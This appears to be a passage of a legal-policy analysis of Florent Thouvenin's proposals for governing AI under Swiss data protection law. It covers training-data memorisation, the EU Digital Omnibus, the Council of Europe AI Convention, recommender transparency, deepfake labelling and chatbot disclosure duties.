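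Both tests depend on how much effort an extraction would take. But the Board disregards whether the company wants to identify anyone and considers what outsiders can do, so a provider cannot rely on its own lack of interest. The Board also expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check, to an appropriate extent, whether it was trained unlawfully. On consent, the Board is closer to Thouvenin, accepting that a developer may rely on a legitimate interest if the processing is necessary and people's own interests do not override it. The opinion does not bind Swiss authorities, but it matters to Swiss companies that come under the GDPR.

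Thouvenin cites two studies of memorisation, from 2019 and 2021. In the 2021 study, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate a large amount of text and searched it for passages copied from the training data. They found hundreds, including some that contained names, telephone numbers and email addresses, and some that appeared in only one training document. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted much longer passages, including most of a few famous novels, from downloadable models and commercial chatbots.

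These results show that a developer cannot assume that memorised text is hard to extract. The problem is greater for downloadable models, because users can run them without the filters that a provider puts on its own chatbot. The results don't show that a chatbot can reproduce the average person's telephone number, because famous novels appear on the web in many copies and repetition makes memorisation much more likely.

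On memorisation, Thouvenin's premise is probably right for most people in a large dataset, but it is wrong for those whose memorised data someone extracts from the model. They are unlikely to know about this beforehand. A weighing of interests that holds "as a rule" can allow some exceptions, provided the developer has looked for them.

In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the danger lies in the later use of a trained model, often against people who were not in the training data. Their objection would apply even if models memorised nothing. For example, medical researchers might train a model to predict an illness from patients' data, and an insurer or employer might later use it to sort applicants. Rules about the training data do not prevent this, so Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would tie the model itself to a purpose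 and control its reuse.

Thouvenin sees no breach of purpose limitation when a developer trains the fracture detector on patients' X-rays. But if an insurer later used the detector to find old fractures in applicants' scans, the patients' X-rays would have helped build a tool for denying people insurance. Thouvenin could answer that the insurer must comply with the Act when it processes the applicants' personal data. This answer works well for the applicants, who have their own rights against the insurer, but less well for the patients, who may have agreed to help medicine but not insurance companies.

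A purpose limit for models would be hard to apply to general-purpose models. The law would have to either forbid them or accept a purpose so broad that it excluded hardly anything. Such a limit makes more sense for specialised models trained on sensitive data. Because the limit would be a new rule, it does not refute Thouvenin's reading of Article 31. But it does show that "no consequences" is true only if one considers training separately from everything the model makes possible.

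### The new statutory example and the EU's Digital Omnibus

Thouvenin considers the present law fairly clear, but in 2026 he recommends that Parliament add the training, validation and testing of AI models to the statutory examples in Article 31(2), on the condition that the controller has taken sufficient measures to prevent anyone from extracting the personal data from the trained model. In 2024 and 2025 he thought that guidance from the FDPIC might be enough.

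This condition addresses the actual risk much better than a rule about publishing results. Developers could meet it by removing duplicates and contact details before training and by trying to extract data from the finished model. But the training needs a justification from the start, and they will only know afterwards whether their measures worked. A developer that failed the condition could also fall back on the general weighing of interests, unless Parliament ruled that out. The AI Convention does not require any rule on training, so the Federal Council could leave such a rule out of its consultation draft.

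Thouvenin points to a similar plan in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on a legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The member states opposed the article in April 2026 (Agence Europe, 2026), although the EU's data protection authorities had supported it on condition that it included safeguards. Similar wording returned in a draft of 21 May, according to *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026).

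The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The provision, now called Article 88bis, is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that.

| | Thouvenin's example | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
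|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Training, validation and testing | Development and operation | Development and operation |
| Effect | Can excuse a breach of a principle | Confirms a legal basis | Confirms a legal basis |
| Objection | Developer can still prevail | Unconditional right | Ordinary GDPR right |

The second row reflects the different structure of the two laws. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to train a model on its old customer records would have to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, whereas Swiss law could excuse the breach in Thouvenin's example.

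The Council is stricter about sensitive data. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that such data may end up in a training set only incidentally, and that a company that finds them must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Thouvenin's proposal has no separate rule for sensitive data and could usefully include this one.

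The campaign group noyb (2026), in *AI*, argues that the EU text would automatically put the interests of AI companies first, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply under the GDPR. Cornelißen replies, in effect, that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legal basis itself requires it. He seems right about the weighing, but noyb has a point about the safeguards, because a reference to an existing right to object adds little. Thouvenin's condition would at least require developers to do something about extraction.

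The Council has also addressed whose point of view determines whether data are personal. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, but it also added a rule on pseudonymised data, which have had identifying details removed. According to Cornelißen, such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but passing them on to somebody who can would again count as processing personal data. A similar rule for models would close the gap in Thouvenin's test, because a provider could no longer rely on its own lack of interest in extracting the data when it gives a model to people who can extract them.

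## How far data protection law can govern AI

AI falls under the Federal Act on Data Protection and the FDPIC's jurisdiction only when it processes personal data, as one of the Commissioner's staff explained at a conference in Lausanne (FDPIC, *Data Protection Day 2026*, 2026). The FDPIC thinks the Act already does a great deal within that limit. Supporters of a general AI law think the limit itself is the problem, while Thouvenin would fill the gaps one by one, partly in the Act and partly elsewhere.

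### What the FDPIC finds in the Act

The FDPIC's *Current data protection legislation is directly applicable to AI*, a notice of May 2025, lists what the Act already requires. Anyone who makes, offers or uses an AI system must disclose what the processing is for, how it works and where the data come from. People who write or speak to a language model have a right to know that it is a machine and whether anyone uses their input to improve it. Anyone who uses AI to fake the face or voice of an identifiable person must clearly say so. The Act permits high-risk processing, but the controller must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to the people concerned and the measures against those risks. In the FDPIC's view, the Act prohibits comprehensive real-time facial recognition and social scoring (the comprehensive observation and evaluation of how people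 live).

Much of this goes beyond the Act's wording. The Act does not mention chatbots or fakes, and Article 19's list of required information does not include how a system works. The FDPIC could reply that the list is only a minimum, since Article 19 also requires whatever information people need to exercise their rights and to make the processing transparent. A court might well accept this argument for a chatbot notice, which takes only one sentence. A duty to disclose how a system works is harder to derive from the same clause, because Parliament granted access to the "logic" only for automated individual decisions.

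The prohibitions are also less firm than they seem. The Act has no list of banned uses, so a private company that breached a principle such as proportionality could still try to justify the breach under Article 31. A company that used facial recognition to identify every passer-by would probably fail, but someone would first have to weigh the interests involved. A federal body would need a statutory basis, which Parliament could create. Cantonal police forces are subject to cantonal data protection law, not the federal Act.

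The FDPIC has closed preliminary investigations into two uses of AI. It found that the retailer Coop's use of AI cameras at its automatic checkouts complied with the Act, and it noted that users of the platform X can object to the use of their public posts to train the chatbot Grok. Both cases were about the handling of data. If Grok gave users dangerous medical advice, the FDPIC would have no obvious reason to step in.

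### The case for a general AI law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, and sorts other systems by risk. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Before selling it, the provider must set up a risk management system, examine the training data for bias, document how the software works and design it so that a human can oversee it. A bank that uses the software must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Act imposes few or no duties for most other systems.

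The main argument for this model is that the people affected cannot check the software themselves, while the provider can test it. A rejected loan applicant who sees only her own letter cannot tell whether the software rejects women more often than men with the same income and debts. The right of access will not help her, because it covers only her own data.

A government factsheet for the *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention*, a participatory workshop on implementing the AI Convention, makes a similar argument. It calls for a risk management framework covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, in companies and public administration, because transparency or data protection measures address the risks only at isolated points. Marti (2024), in *Die KI-Konvention des Europarats*, also wants to hold technology companies accountable at the beginning of the AI value chain.

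The Swiss impact assessment covers some of this, but the controller is responsible for carrying it out. A company that sells scoring software without running it may never process an applicant's data, so it may not have to do an assessment.

A drawback of the EU's approach is that the AI Act, like the Swiss initiative on partly automated decisions, depends on a definition of AI. The Act's definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A bank that replaced its neural network with a points table written by its staff would therefore not be subject to the Act's duties, even though an applicant might get the same refusal.

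### Rules for effects

This is the kind of result Thouvenin wants to avoid. In their 2024 journal article on a legal framework for AI, he and Volz argued against regulating AI as a technology, as the 2021 position paper had. A rule should depend on what happens to people, whichever tool is used. Thouvenin applies this to deepfakes, for example, which are dangerous because viewers take them for genuine. A video falsified by hand can deceive people just as well.

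In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, the Swiss business federation economiesuisse similarly asks the state to regulate the process, not the tool, and to make only isolated improvements because many laws are already "KI-ready". Thouvenin shares the premise but wants somewhat more new law. He also departs from technology neutrality once, since his proposed statutory example on training refers specifically to AI models. A neutral version would have to cover any use of personal data to develop a statistical tool.

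In practice, Thouvenin's approach is closer to the AI Act in some fields than in others. For medical devices, autonomous vehicles, drones and critical infrastructure, he thinks Parliament should consider adding transparency duties to the existing sector rules. The AI Act similarly leaves vehicles and drones largely to sector legislation. The main difference is in lending, hiring and education, which the AI Act treats as high-risk but where no Swiss authority checks software before anyone uses it. A rule aimed at concrete harms works best when somebody can see the harm, and a slight bias spread over thousands of loan decisions is hard to see from outside.

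### What the AI Convention demands of companies

The AI Convention partly determines how much Switzerland must do about private companies, and Thouvenin reads it narrowly. The treaty's provisions do not apply directly, so Parliament has to turn them into Swiss law and has a lot of freedom in how it does so. Article 3 requires states to apply the treaty to public authorities, but for private actors, states only have to address the risks and effects of AI systems.

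He then turns to the treaty's purpose, which is to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In Switzerland, fundamental rights generally bind the state and not private persons, and upholding the rule of law is the state's task alone. For private parties, that leaves two situations:

- Men and women have a right to equal pay for work of equal value. This is probably the only fundamental right that binds private employers directly, and it also applies when they use AI to set wages.
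- Some private activities affect how democracy functions. He thinks this probably concerns only the media and large communication platforms.

A bank's credit scoring falls under neither. Burkhalter also writes in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* that the convention primarily covers state actors, but this does not show how far the convention's weaker duty for private actors extends.

The doubtful step in Thouvenin's argument concerns fundamental rights. A company can endanger someone's privacy even if the constitution does not bind the company directly, and human rights treaties commonly oblige states to protect people from each other. If the convention covered private actors only where fundamental rights already bind them, its separate rule on private actors would have very little effect outside the media and platforms. The preamble also encourages attention to wider risks, including those to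 health, employment and the environment (German text in the EU's official journal, Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026). A preamble creates no duties, but companies cause many of these risks.

Thouvenin accepts that Swiss authorities must also give fundamental rights some effect between private persons. He uses this to guide how Parliament implements the treaty, but not to decide which companies it covers. His narrow reading of the treaty does not limit his own proposals much, because he wants Parliament to go beyond the treaty where that makes sense. But that reading would allow the government to ratify the treaty without doing anything about private credit scoring.

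### A general duty to explain AI systems

Article 8 of the convention requires transparency appropriate to the context and the risks. According to its explanatory report, this includes understandable explanations of why a system produced a certain result, such as a list of the factors it used. People should also be able to understand how the system produces its results. There are technical limits to this, according to the report, because these systems derive their own rules from statistical relationships in data.

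Thouvenin objects to turning this into a general duty for private parties. Such a duty would restrict economic freedom and the guarantee of property, which also protects trade secrets and intellectual property. Under the Swiss constitution, the state may restrict these rights only if the restriction is in the public interest and proportionate. He thinks a duty covering every private AI system would hardly meet these conditions, but one that protects patients' health could.

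This is partly convincing, because hardly anyone needs an explanation of how a spam filter works. But a legislature can also limit the duty according to what is at stake for the person. Article 86 of the AI Act does this for most high-risk systems. A person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would cover a decision by a clerk who considers a credit score along with the applicant's payslips and debts, which Thouvenin's "essentially automated" test leaves out.

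His constitutional objection is much weaker against a duty of this kind. A bank could name the factors that counted most without revealing how its model combines them, so it could keep its trade secrets. He could still object that a bank need not explain a refusal by a human either. It is a political choice whether to exempt automated refusals for that reason or to question the freedom to refuse without giving reasons.

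### Recommender systems

Thouvenin himself thinks data protection law falls short here. Suppose that, before a national vote, someone's social media feed fills up with videos opposing the proposal. She can ask the platform what personal data it processes about her, and may learn that it has classified her as interested in farming, but she cannot find out why this led to the videos. The right to learn the logic behind a decision applies only to automated individual decisions, which must have a legal consequence or affect the person considerably, and a single recommendation does neither. A campaign of recommendations might affect her considerably, but Article 21 covers only individual decisions.

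Thouvenin therefore relies on the Draft Platforms Act (VE-KomPG), a preliminary draft law on communication platforms and search engines that the government published in October 2025. Article 18 would require large platforms and search engines to state in their terms and conditions the most important parameters of their recommender systems and the weight of each. He approves of the article covering these systems whether or not they use AI, and he thinks it would satisfy the convention on this point.

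The duty would probably help journalists and researchers more than the woman with the farming videos, because few people read terms and conditions, and a list of parameters describes how the system works in general. To get even a rough idea of why she saw a particular video, she would need both laws, so that she could combine the list with the data from her access request. The duty also requires far more disclosure than a list of factors in a loan decision, so Thouvenin evidently does not treat trade secrets as decisive when he considers the public interest strong enough.

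The Federal Council decided in October 2026 to go ahead with the law. ICTjournal's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports 136 favourable or rather favourable responses to the consultation and 53 unfavourable or rather unfavourable ones. Google Switzerland and Meta rejected the draft. The government kept the threshold that limits the law to services reaching 10 per cent of the Swiss population, but made clear that the law also covers AI-based search engines. Their inclusion matters because someone who asks one about a referendum may get a single answer instead of a list of links. The responsible department is to prepare the bill for Parliament by the end of June 2027.

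### Labelling inauthentic content

Under the convention, states should also make AI-generated content identifiable, and the Federal Council has considered a general labelling duty that would cover private persons too. Thouvenin opposes this duty. AI-generated content was rare and mostly poor when the negotiations began in 2022, but people and machines now produce much content together, and he expects that most people no longer assume a human made everything they see. He suggests it might make more sense to label purely human work, which its makers could do voluntarily, as with handmade goods.

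He also objects that no line separates human from AI-generated content. Copyright law has the same problem because it protects only human creations, but there the uncertainty affects only whether a work is protected, not whether anyone has a duty.

The point about drawing a line is stronger than the point about habit. Thouvenin cites studies showing that people struggle to tell AI-generated content from human content. Someone who knows that any video may be fake still does not know which of two videos is real, and may stop believing the real one.

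His own, narrower proposal would require large platforms to label inauthentic content that is politically or socially relevant, such as a video in which a politician appears to say something she never said. Their terms would oblige users to label such content themselves. The platforms would not have to monitor content, but they would have to check whether a reported post was authentic and label it if it was not. He sees no need for a similar law for the media, because the Swiss Press Council's guidelines of January 2024 already call for labels and, as far as he can see, the major media follow them.

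The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, mentions labelling only as one possible measure against systemic risks. Thouvenin would make labelling compulsory, but for less content. The Draft Platforms Act contains no such duty, and the Federal Council did not include one in the changes it announced in October 2026. Users will, however, be able to report any content they think is illegal, instead of only certain offences such as hate speech. That could help a politician whose face appears in a deepfake, since the deepfake may violate her personality rights, but it would do less against an invented story about election fraud that names nobody.

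Thouvenin admits that "politically or socially relevant" is very broad, but accepts this because he thinks a label does little harm. He expects platforms to label content when in doubt, and considers this unproblematic or even desirable. This seems too relaxed. If a genuine recording embarrasses a candidate just before an election, her supporters could report it as fake, and a cautious platform might label it. Voters would then disbelieve something true. The law would at least need to provide a quick way to challenge a label.

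It is also unclear what a platform would have to check. With a deepfake, it can check whether the politician said the words. But Thouvenin also mentions automatically produced fake news about election fraud. If authenticity includes whether a text is true, the platform has to investigate the alleged fraud, which is much more work than recognising a manipulated video.

### Knowing that one is dealing with a machine

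Under Article 15 of the convention, people who interact with an AI system should be told that it is not a human. Thouvenin could have exempted private companies on his narrow reading, since a conversation with a shop's chatbot rarely affects equal pay or democracy. He still wants a general rule, because most people seem to want to know and telling them takes little effort.

The rule would not require a notice if the circumstances make it obvious that a machine is answering, as Thouvenin thinks they do with a customer service chatbot. Otherwise, the company should design the interaction so that people realize this. It would have to inform them actively only if such a design is impossible or makes no sense. He wants to avoid something like cookie banners, which everybody clicks away. But chatbots now write fluently enough that a customer may be unsure, particularly if the bot has a human first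 name, so "obvious" would need a strict reading.

If an employee sends customers replies that a machine has drafted, it is hard to say whether the customers are dealing with the employee or the machine. Thouvenin raises the same problem against general labelling. It is probably less serious here, because many conversations involve no human at all, but the law would still have to specify how much an employee must contribute to count as the one replying.

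Thouvenin would put the duty in the Data Protection Act, perhaps next to the duty to inform about automated decisions in Article 21. He agrees with the FDPIC that one can already derive a similar duty from the Act, but only with some "legal imagination", so he prefers an express rule. The rule would cover any machine, with or without AI.

The rule would also apply where the machine processes no personal data, and Thouvenin gives the example of a serving robot. He concedes that such a rule does not fit the structure of a data protection statute, but he sees no other law that could contain it and thinks Parliament should accept this. In 2020 he and Früh had criticised data protection law because its rules on automated decisions do not cover decisions made without personal data.

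The two positions are compatible, since in both he thinks the use of personal data is a poor test of who needs information. The mismatch he accepts in 2026 is also small. People can see that a serving robot is a machine, so his rule would rarely require a notice for one. A machine that could pass for a human usually talks or writes to people, so it normally processes personal data. An anonymous telephone line that only gives opening hours might be an exception.

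The gap Thouvenin criticised in 2020 is larger, and his 2026 proposals do not close it. The revised Act protects only natural persons. If a bank's software rejects a loan application from a bakery run as a limited company, based only on the company's accounts, the bank does not have to tell the owner that a machine decided. If Parliament is willing to add one duty to the Act that does not depend on personal data, it could do the same for automated decisions.

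Using the Data Protection Act would also raise practical problems, because Parliament would have to widen its scope and give the FDPIC powers over cases that involve no personal data. The Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading business conduct, might suit a rule about shops and banks better, but it would not cover public authorities. The Data Protection Act would at least put businesses and public authorities under the same rule.

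### What other laws would have to do

The 2021 position paper treats discrimination, manipulation and liability as separate problems alongside data protection. For example, a landlord can use accurate data for a purpose the applicant knows about and still refuse her because of her origin. Data protection law may help her discover this, but it does not entitle her to the flat. A chatbot can pressure lonely customers into buying things without misusing their data. Someone injured by a delivery robot needs compensation regardless of what data the robot processed.

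Thouvenin has announced separate articles on discrimination and on supervision. Supervision may be the harder subject, because the FDPIC has no authority over AI systems that process no personal data, and sector regulators cover only their own fields.

The government's consultation draft on implementing the convention, now expected in spring 2027, should cover both subjects, as well as transparency and data protection. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, the government published an overview of planned measures in individual sectors in October 2026, along with a toolkit for companies and associations that want to draw up a voluntary AI code. Of Thouvenin's five proposals, only the duty to explain recommender systems appears in a draft law so far.
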